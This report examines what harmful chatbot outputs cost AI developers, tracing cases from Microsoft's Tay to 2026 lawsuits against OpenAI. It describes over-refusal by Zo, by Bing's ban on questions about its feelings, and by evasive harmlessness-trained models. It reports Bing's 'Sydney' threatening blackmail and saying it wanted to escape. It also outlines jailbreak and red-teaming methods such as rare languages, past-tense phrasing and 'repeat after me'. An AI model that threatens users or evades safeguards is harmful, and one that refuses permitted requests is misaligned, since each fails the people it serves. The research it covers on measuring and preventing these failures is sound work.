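# What harmful chatbot outputs cost AI developers, and how those costs shape safety work before release

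## How a harmful output becomes a cost to the developer

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which occasionally produce harmful outputs. These are text, images or audio that abuse someone or could lead to injury or crime, such as racial slurs, sexual scenes involving children, encouragement to self-harm, or advice to take a dangerous dose of medicine. Developers bear some of the cost when they lose customers' trust, pay lawyers and settlements, and answer to regulators. Victims bear the rest, and this division strongly affects how much a company will spend on preventing harm before it releases a model.

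### Why models produce harmful outputs

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that a company has trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. That text includes abuse, pornography and quack medicine, so the model can produce more of the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed synthesis of the research, that the training objective captures only part of what developers want. This is another source of bad advice, because a model can predict the next word well without giving accurate and helpful information, even if the two often coincide.

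Developers therefore add post-training, a later stage that teaches the model how to answer and what to refuse. People or other models grade sample answers, and the training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Most of what the model learned earlier remains, so refusals can fail when a request is phrased in an unfamiliar way. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which testers got past safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in the training data, or by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Post-training can also make a model less reliable. In one study they describe, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

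Developers use red teaming to find such failures before users do. People or automated systems deliberately try to get a model to produce harmful outputs, and they can adapt their attacks to that model, which a fixed test cannot do. But the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a clean result does not mean the risk is low.

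Two other controls work without retraining the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set the chatbot's tone, role and limits. An employee can rewrite it in minutes, which can make the chatbot's outputs better or worse. A content filter is a separate system that blocks or flags the model's inputs or outputs. A stricter filter stops more harm but also causes more over-refusal, where the product declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

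None of these measures catches every harmful output, so companies use several together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training lets through one harmful output in 10,000 conversations and a filter catches 99 of every 100 of those. One conversation in a million would then show the user a harmful output. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the layers fail independently, and an odd phrasing that gets past one may well get past the other.

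The company that trains a model, the developer, may be different from the company that offers it to users, the deployer. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A retailer that licenses a model for its customer-service assistant is only a deployer. It writes the system prompt and chooses the audience but does not train the model. When such an assistant gives dangerous advice, each company can blame the other, and courts have only recently begun to decide which is liable.

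### Three routes from output to cost

If a chatbot gives a user with epilepsy a schedule for coming off an anti-seizure drug, the quickest consequence is publicity. The user posts a screenshot, a reporter picks it up, and the company spends the following weeks apologising and fixing the product while some customers leave. This can happen even if nobody is injured or has grounds to sue. The loss is hard to estimate because customers rarely explain why they left.

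If the user follows the schedule and comes to harm, the user or the family may sue. The case can end in dismissal, a settlement or damages, and the developer pays legal fees whatever the outcome. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a similar case from October 2026, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had designed a tapering schedule for the medication that was keeping her alive.

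The remaining route is enforcement. A public authority receives a complaint, investigates and may seek a penalty, while legislators may write a new law. The authority does not have to prove that a particular person was injured. It can claim that the company deceived the public, for example about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that deception was the main charge when eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026; the states listed dangerous medical advice among the harms. Florida had already sued in June, and at least ten states had sued by mid-November, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). An investigation can harm a company well before any penalty. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO looms* (Condon, 2026) reported that several states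 subpoenaed OpenAI only days after it filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. OpenAI said that it took the states' concerns seriously and already had measures to protect its users.

These routes feed one another, as the history of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows. In May 2025, attorneys general from 28 states wrote to the company about "recent reporting" that its AI assistant exposed children to sexually explicit content (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). On 14 August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots hold "sensual" chats with children, and Senator Edward Markey cited the article in a letter of his own. *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, from Georgetown Law, recounts that another senator then demanded documents, the Federal Trade Commission opened a study of companion chatbots, and 44 attorneys general warned the industry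 that they would hold it accountable. The attorneys general sent their letter eleven days after the Reuters article to about a dozen companies, most of which had no part in Meta's rules, and cited two private lawsuits as well as press reports (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

Enforcement then led to more publicity. New Mexico's attorney general was already suing Meta over harm to children when he won an order for the company's chatbot records in November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Internal Meta documents in the same case became public the following January. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) used them to report an allegation that the chief executive had let minors use AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The New Mexico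 Department of Justice puts the total Meta must pay in the state at $942 million, but the case was mainly about social media, and nobody can say how much of the sum is due to the chatbot documents.

Private plaintiffs can also benefit from official files. In April 2026 prosecutors in Florida gave the Florida Phoenix, a nonprofit news outlet, more than 13,000 messages between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. The state's attorney general opened an inquiry after the records surfaced, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. He soon opened a criminal investigation as well and subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats of harm, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). In May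 the widow of one victim sued. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reported that her suit came after state authorities had disclosed what the chatbot told the accused. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources. The disclosures gave plaintiffs evidence that normally takes months of court procedure to obtain. They may not have caused the litigation, because a lawyer for another victim's family was already planning a suit when the *Phoenix* published.

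### The expected cost

A short formula puts the routes together:

C = N × p × (rR + sL + gF)

C is the developer's expected cost over a period, N is the number of conversations, and p is the rate of harmful outputs per conversation. A share r of those outputs leads to publicity at an average cost of R, a share s leads to legal claims at an average cost of L, and a share g leads to enforcement at an average cost of F.

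The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, or 3.65 billion a year, and produces one harmful output per million conversations. That makes 3,650 harmful outputs a year.

| Route | Share of harmful outputs | Events a year | Average cost | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | 1 in 500 | 7.3 | $500,000 | $3.65 million |
| Claims | 1 in 1,000 | 3.65 | $2 million | $7.3 million |
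| Enforcement | 1 in 5,000 | 0.73 | $10 million | $7.3 million |
| Total | | | | $18.25 million |

Harmful outputs cost the developer $5,000 each on average, although the great majority cost it nothing. Halving the rate of harmful outputs per conversation would save about $9.1 million a year, and a developer that considered only its own finances would pay up to that much for the improvement. The number of conversations affects the total cost as much as the error rate does. At 300 million conversations a day, the same model would produce 109,500 harmful outputs a year with no change in its error rate.

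Rare, very large losses are hard to see in averages. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay US states up to $17.1 billion over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. That settlement concerned social media, but it suggests how much states can extract from a technology company. If the developer in the example faced a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a loss that size, its expected annual cost would rise by $171 million, more than nine times the total in the table. Its accounts would still show no such loss in 99 years out of 100.

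The formula also doesn't show how often one output leads to all three costs. If the routes were independent, the invented shares would imply that this happens about once in 685,000 years. The Florida State conversations led to all three between April and June of 2026. Expected costs still add up correctly when events coincide, provided that the shares are right, but a bad year becomes far worse than the average suggests. Publicity also raises s and g.

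A deeper weakness is that some costs do not come from individual outputs. The August 2025 scandal at Meta centered on a written policy, and a deception claim depends on what a company told the public. A company could lower F or g without changing p by promising less in its marketing or improving its internal rules. It is also hard to estimate p, because tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves with real users.

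### Costs that fall on other people

Even a perfect estimate of the developer's costs would leave out most of the harm that falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. In their example, someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The person in the images suffers the psychological and social harm, and the product's price does not reflect it.

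Each of these features lowers r, s or g in the formula. When harm is spread thinly over many people, hardly anyone loses enough to hire a lawyer. When harm is delayed, the evidence weakens, and the executives who chose to release the model may have left by the time someone files a claim. Third parties were never customers, so they have no business to withdraw. Suppose the average harmful output in the example does $20,000 of damage to people (another invented figure). The year's harm then totals $73 million, but the developer has a financial reason to weigh only $18.25 million of it.

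*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that experts see the same split, based on a three-round survey of 272 of them on 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose models the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. The study treats this as a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the loss. The survey supports the reasoning, but it covers opinions about risks well beyond chatbot conversations and doesn't measure how any developer behaves.

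Public enforcement closes part of the gap, because a state can add up losses that no single person would sue over. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction and cognitive harm, and seeks damages on behalf of Floridians. Third parties are in a weaker position when they sue for themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that, in a separate case over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If courts accept that argument, s drops close to zero for people attacked by a chatbot's user, and the developer's incentive to protect them will depend on publicity and state enforcement.

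## 2016 to 2022: public embarrassment as the main cost

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a developer whose chatbot abused people could expect little more than bad press. Chatbots were novelties that few people relied on for advice, so offensive replies seldom caused injuries that courts compensate, and regulators had barely begun to look at them. A company could usually end the coverage by switching the product off, which was cheap when the product earned little or nothing.

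### Tay and Zo

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was designed to write like a 19-year-old American and to learn from the people who talked to it. Microsoft had some reason to expect a quiet launch, because Xiaoice, a similar chatbot it ran in China, had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. Tay also had safe, prewritten answers on a few contentious subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police in 2014.

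Hostile users soon got around these precautions. Many told Tay to "repeat after me" and then dictated racist or sexist messages, which it posted publicly. Tay also wrote offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. Asked by a user whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied that the Holocaust was made up. Staff began deleting the worst tweets while Tay kept posting new ones. Microsoft suspended the account about 16 hours after the launch, by which time Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, roughly 100 a minute.

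Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. On 25 March it apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, staff accidentally put Tay back online during a test. The chatbot tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop and flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft took it down permanently.

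Tay was clearly attacked, but the attack worked because Microsoft had let a public chatbot learn from anonymous strangers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said at the time that Tay's behaviour was understandable, since it was copying deliberately offensive people and Microsoft had not taught it what was inappropriate. Microsoft apologised, cancelled the experiment and faced years of unflattering comparisons. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said that Tay had greatly influenced how the company approached AI.

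The first product shaped by that influence was Zo, which Microsoft launched in December 2016. Zo refused to discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether a user's remark was hostile, friendly or neutral, although it would talk about Christianity. This early case of over-refusal most affected Muslim and Jewish users, who might mention these subjects in ordinary conversation. Despite the restrictions, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter in 2017, during an exchange about healthcare, that the Qur'an was violent. Zo probably raised the subject itself, which a rule triggered by certain words in a user's message can't prevent. Microsoft closed Zo in stages during 2019.

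### Lee Luda

In South Korea, an offensive chatbot led to a fine, though the fine was not for its offensive language. The chatbot, Lee Luda, was made by the startup Scatter Lab. It had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In early January 2021, users complained that it used racist, homophobic and ableist language. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the press coverage prompted the country's data protection regulator to open an investigation on 12 January.

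The investigators found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 people who had used its earlier apps. The chatbot chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. Users had agreed to terms that mentioned "new service development", which the regulator judged too vague to count as consent. Scatter Lab had also posted material on the code-sharing site GitHub that included 1,431 messages revealing names, places and relationships. In April the regulator fined the company 103.3 million won (then about $92,900) for eight breaches of privacy law, none of which concerned the slurs.

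Scatter Lab had already given up more than the fine when it decided to discard both the Iruda database and the model. Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reported the decision, along with the company's claim that neither contained information that could identify anyone. *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that a Seoul court rejected that defence in June 2025 and awarded damages to the users who had sued. The awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won each, and the company appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). If all 600,000 people had sued and won the lowest amount, the total would have been 60 billion won, about 580 times the fine.

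Luda's insults were expensive mainly because they drew attention to other problems. A developer that considers only the offence when estimating the cost of an offensive output will underestimate it if an investigation would reveal other breaches.

### AI Dungeon

The costs of AI Dungeon's harmful outputs fell mostly on its deployer, Latitude, a startup in Utah that launched the game in December 2019. Players typed what their character did, and a language model developed by OpenAI wrote what happened next. In July 2020, Latitude moved to GPT-3, OpenAI's newest model. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI made most customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude, whose game OpenAI used in its marketing as an example of what the technology could do.

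Players had noticed from the early months that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. According to OpenAI, a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the model to produce such scenes, and OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. But AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* says that Latitude became aware of the stories itself and approached OpenAI. Latitude then had to choose between writing its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked the fantasy violence that adventure games depend on. It believed that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down. Whether invented text of this kind is illegal depends on the country, and both companies acted without a court ruling.

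Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without telling players. The filter reacted to innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and an automatic system banned some people who had done nothing wrong. Staff also began to read private stories that the filter had flagged. This enraged the players, probably many, who used the game to write sexual fiction about adults. One player who had found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures, examined 188,000 of them and found sexually explicit words in 31%. His count did not measure how many involved children.

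Utah Business reported three weeks later that the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, had dropped to 2.6. Angry players were deliberately posting bad reviews, so the drop overstates how many left. But some did look elsewhere. The chat server of a new rival, NovelAI, grew from no members to more than 6,000 in a few days. NovelAI was building on an open model that OpenAI did not control.

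Latitude stopped reading private stories that August and later changed its main AI supplier, so OpenAI lost business too. Latitude also discovered that the game had produced some of the forbidden scenes unprompted, and that Latitude had banned players for words they did not write. It had trained the model further on adventure stories without screening them properly, and some of the text was unsafe. By Latitude's account, OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data.

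### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta released two language models to the public in 2022 and responded in opposite ways when each drew criticism. The first, BlenderBot 3, went online on 5 August for adults in the United States. Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that within days it was repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. The chatbot also described Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as "too creepy and manipulative", though it praised him to other users.

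Meta kept BlenderBot running. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, conceded in a statement that the responses were painful to see, but argued that researchers need public trials to build robust systems (Meta AI, 2022). Users had to acknowledge that the chatbot might offend them and promise not to provoke offensive responses. Meta had also developed training methods, which Tay had lacked, that gave less weight to feedback from people who seemed to be misleading the model. Meyer thought Meta's position was fair and remarked on how much attitudes had changed since 2016.

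Pineau also published a rate of inappropriate messages, which Microsoft had not done for Tay. A quarter of participants gave feedback, covering 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, and they flagged 0.11%, or about 286, as inappropriate. The true rate may be higher, since not everyone who sees an offensive message reports it. A rate of 0.11% is bearable in an experiment with 70,000 conversations, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce 11,000 inappropriate messages daily even if the chatbot wrote only one message in each.

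Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, the second model, on 17 November 2022, after three days. It had trained Galactica on data that included 48 million scientific papers and advertised it as able to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. A year later, VentureBeat described the outcry over text from Galactica that sounded plausible but was factually wrong. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) observed that Galactica had at least avoided the racism that had made other chatbots fail. Galactica's team said that researchers could still request the models. According to The Conversation, the code stayed public, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained about the reaction.

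The most likely reason for the difference is what Meta had promised. It had introduced BlenderBot as an experiment that would sometimes be rude, so offensive replies embarrassed the company but didn't contradict what it had said. An assistant for scientists, by contrast, is useless to them if it invents plausible findings.

### From scandal to research method

While companies were apologising, researchers were working out how to measure and prevent this kind of failure. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built one of the first large tests, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took about 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half, and had five language models each complete the first half 25 times. An automatic classifier scored every completion for toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic completion for 87% of the toxic openings and for half of the harmless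 ones. These figures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so a typical completion was much milder, but a model with millions of users generates far more than 25 replies. During the AI Dungeon affair, Gururangan told Wired that it was very hard to know how such models would behave "in the wild".

Asking a model to complete half-sentences doesn't closely resemble a conversation with a modern chatbot, since these are trained to refuse harmful requests. Newer tests explicitly request harmful output and check whether the model complies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024), one of the best known, covers 510 harmful behaviours, including harassment and help with cybercrime and chemical weapons.

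Microsoft admitted that it had overlooked the specific attack used on Tay, so a fixed list of prompts would not have caught it. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) opens with that episode and describes a way to automate the attackers. One language model wrote 500,000 questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) answered them, and a classifier flagged more than 18,000 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. The researchers then rewarded the questioning model for drawing out offensive replies. This raised the rate above 40% but made the questions repetitive, and many were variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

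Most of those attacks consisted of a single question. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao et al., 2023) describes an attacking model that reads each refusal and revises its request, often succeeding in fewer than 20 tries. Developers now use human testers alongside automated attackers that plan over whole conversations.

Developers also needed a way to remove the failures they found. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's approach, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked the outputs of different models. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then used its predictions as a score to train InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.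 InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request it did no better than GPT-3, and when a prompt asked for abuse, it was more abusive. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, so it would not have helped with Tay, whose users deliberately prompted it for offensive output.

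Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tackled this weakness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In about 44,000 comparisons, workers asked the model for help and chose the better of two replies. In another 42,000, they tried to provoke it and marked the more harmful reply. Raters preferred the resulting assistant's answers to those of professional writers 57% of the time. But the two aims conflicted, and models trained too heavily on harmlessness became evasive, answering sensitive questions by telling people to seek therapy. Zo, which used far cruder technology, had shown much the same fault.

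Developers still use human ratings of this kind, but no longer rely on them alone. Later in 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model replaces the workers and judges harmlessness against written principles. OpenAI has since trained models to reason about the text of its safety policy before they answer. All this work made chatbots much less likely to insult people, though critics later argued that an inoffensive model can still be unsafe.

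### Why Google waited

By 2022 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but the public could try it only in a few structured exercises. On 30 November that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way as InstructGPT. OpenAI called the release a research preview and warned that the chatbot would sometimes follow harmful instructions. Within about a week ChatGPT was widely discussed in the technology industry, and employees at a Google staff meeting asked whether their company had missed its chance.

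According to a CNBC report summarised in Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products. Dean was particularly worried about bias, toxicity and safety in anything connected with search, and noted that such models invent answers when they are unsure. Entrepreneur, also drawing on CNBC, quoted him as saying Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup".

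The two men were explaining a decision that already looked like a mistake, so they had reason to attribute it to prudence. But others have given similar explanations. LeCun said that established companies had more to lose than "cash-hungry startups", according to The Decoder, though he was defending Meta's own lack of a rival product and also cited major flaws in the systems. Noam Shazeer's account is the most useful because it concerns a decision he made before ChatGPT existed. He and his colleague Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot that became very popular inside Google. In an interview, *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), he recalled that they had concluded there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", and had left to found Character.AI. Shazeer said the new company offered companions because an artificial friend could make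 things up, whereas a medical chatbot would have needed great care about false information. Google's caution kept such a product from its own customers, but Character.AI, which had less reputation to protect, released one to the public.

In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) told a Stanford audience that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He admitted in the same answer that Google had not taken its own research seriously enough or invested enough in computing power. Fear for its reputation was therefore one cause of Google's delay in releasing a chatbot, but nobody outside the company can say how much it contributed.

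A large company might fear a scandal more than a startup would because it has more revenue to lose. If a scandal drove away 1% of customers, a company with $200 billion in annual revenue would lose $2 billion, while a startup with $20 million would lose $200,000. The large company can also lose customers from products unrelated to the chatbot, the danger that Pichai and Dean described.

The scandals of these years offer little support for that fear. Tay did no visible lasting damage to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI three years later, and Meta released Galactica soon after BlenderBot. Small companies suffered most for their size. They have less money to lose, but a scandal can more easily ruin them. Scatter Lab had to discard its model, and Latitude alienated the players it depended on.

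The startup does have more to gain. OpenAI had no search engine to protect, while Google risked harming its main business even if its chatbot worked perfectly. People who get an answer from a chatbot have less need for a page of links with advertisements beside it. Within weeks, ChatGPT's success meant that waiting was also risky for Google. In February 2023, Google announced a public chatbot, Bard.

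## 2023 to 2024: rushed launches, share prices and overcorrection

After ChatGPT's release, a developer that delayed its own chatbot risked losing users to a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of testing would cut the expected cost of harmful outputs by $10 million. If no rival offers a comparable product, the delay might cost $2 million in revenue, so the testing is worth doing. If a rival is already signing up customers who may never come back, the delay might cost $50 million, so the developer launches early even though the chatbot is equally risky in both cases.

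The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things they could fix later. He expected the first company with a product to win in the long run because it had started first. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the next day, and Google held its own event the day after that.

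### Bing and "Sydney"

Microsoft opened the new Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of users, and within days it was threatening some of them. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, declared its love for him and claimed that he was not happily married. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page, as Mollman recounted in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023).

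Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, traced the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Length matters because a chatbot predicts each reply from text that includes its earlier replies, so one hostile reply makes another more likely.

Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically have turned up such long and intricate chats. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran Microsoft's consumer marketing, made a similar case for public trials. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticised the practice.

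But Microsoft had already run a trial outside the lab. In November 2022 a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed" and said nobwould believe her if she reported it. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged testing Sydney in India. According to Semafor, the representative who answered seemed to have no idea what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, at first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then conceded that his team had missed some cases.

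Parakhin may well have believed what he said, but even a sincere denial can slow the response to a problem. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,893 press reports of AI incidents by how organisations and others responded, with a separate category for avoidance and denial. They argue that denial delays the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need, which can prolong people's exposure to harm.

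Microsoft's partner OpenAI had also urged it to slow down, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reports that a later New Yorker investigation found the Indian trial had bypassed a safety board that the two companies had set up to review systems before release. Microsoft first denied testing OpenAI's GPT-4 in India, then confirmed it. If these accounts are right, Microsoft needed somebody to read the complaints and somebody with the power to delay the launch more than it needed further laboratory testing.

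On 17 February Microsoft introduced a simple fix, limiting users to five turns per conversation and 50 a day (a turn is one question and one reply). Only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 messages or more. The company also made Bing end the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, a crude rule that also blocked harmless questions. Within days, Microsoft reported that many users had asked for longer chats. It soon raised the limit to six turns per conversation and announced that it had fixed behaviour that "unnecessarily constrained responses". The limit reached 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day on 1 June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

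There is little sign that the episode hurt Bing commercially. In the first week, 71% of user ratings of its AI answers were positive. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported soon afterwards that the search engine had reached 100 million daily users, largely because of the chatbot. The publicity about Sydney may have deterred some people and attracted others. StatCounter estimated that Bing's share of worldwide searches stayed at roughly 3% throughout 2023, so Microsoft gained little ground on Google.

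### The fall in Alphabet's value

Google's embarrassment that week seemed far more expensive. In an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot answered a question about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries by saying that the telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Fortune (2023) pointed out that a telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Reuters noticed the mistake shortly before Google's event on 8 February. That day the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

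Alphabet's shares may have fallen partly for other reasons, although people often blame the one wrong answer. Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* gave a second reason in its opening sentence, which said that the event itself had failed to impress. Google did not explain how or when it would build Bard into its search engine, whereas Microsoft had shown a working product the day before. The wider market was also falling. Valetkevitch (2023) reported that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 1.1% as Federal Reserve officials signalled further interest rate rises.

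Economists use an event study to remove the market's part of such a fall. They first measure how a share usually moves with the market, often over several months before the event. They then use that relationship to predict the share's return on the day in question, and subtract the prediction from what happened:

AR = R − (a + b × M)

AR is the abnormal return, R is the share's actual return and M is the market's return. The regression estimates a, the share's average return when the market is flat, and b, its sensitivity to the market. If a were zero and b were 1.1 (invented values), the market's fall would predict a 1.2% drop in Alphabet's shares, and the abnormal return would be −6.5%, or about $84 billion of the $100 billion loss.

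The next step is to compare that figure with the share's ordinary fluctuations. If Alphabet's abnormal return typically varied by 1.8 percentage points a day, also an invented figure, a fall of 6.5 points would be very unlikely to be chance, and something specific to Alphabet would have caused most of it. But the calculation could not separate the effects of the wrong answer and the disappointing event, because investors learned of both on the same morning, though minute-by-minute prices might help a little.

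The benchmark can also distort estimates of abnormal loss. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of the chipmaker Intel, whose announcement of a delay in 2020 lifted the shares of its rival AMD. An index that includes AMD then falls less than it should, which makes Intel's abnormal loss look too large. Microsoft's shares rose around 3% during the day of Google's event, which could have distorted the comparison in the same way. Alphabet was also the biggest drag on the S&P 500, so part of the market's fall was its own, which would make its abnormal loss look too small.

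Without an event study, the $100 billion fall shows only that investors became more pessimistic about Alphabet on a day when it had several kinds of bad news. It is also a poor measure of the cost of harmful outputs, because a mistake about astronomy injures nobody and investors' main worry was that Google might lose its search business to Microsoft. If that worry drove the fall, it gave Google a reason to move faster.

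### What event studies of AI incidents have found

A few event studies cover many incidents at once, so unrelated news tends to average out. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies' shares fell more than large ones', and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the strongest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

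A chatbot that insults an ethnic group would probably count as a failure of fairness, the kind of failure that moved share prices least. If that pattern holds for chatbots, investors give developers a stronger reason to prevent wrong answers than to prevent abuse. The result on company size fits the record before 2023, when scandals hurt startups such as Latitude more than they hurt Microsoft.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) gives a much larger estimate, an average abnormal loss of 21.04%. It covers only five US companies, so one collapse could account for much of the average. Companies with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others, and investors may have been selling for those reasons.

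All these findings about AI incidents might weaken under stricter tests, as happened in research on cyberattacks, which has a longer history. Earlier studies had found that attacks significantly reduced the value of the companies affected. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* used data from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant effect across the market as a whole after correcting for two problems. Share prices become more volatile around an incident, so noise can look like an effect in an ordinary test. Companies' shares also move together, so incidents that happen close in time are not independent evidence.

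### Tessa

Charities that offer chatbots also risk losing the trust of the people they serve. In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, announced that it would close its helpline, whose staff had recently voted to form a union. It planned to keep offering Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. In late May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and reported that it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Weight-loss programmes often give such advice, but it can be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

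NEDA withdrew Tessa within about a day of Maxwell's post, just before the helpline was due to close. People looking for help lost both services at almost the same time.

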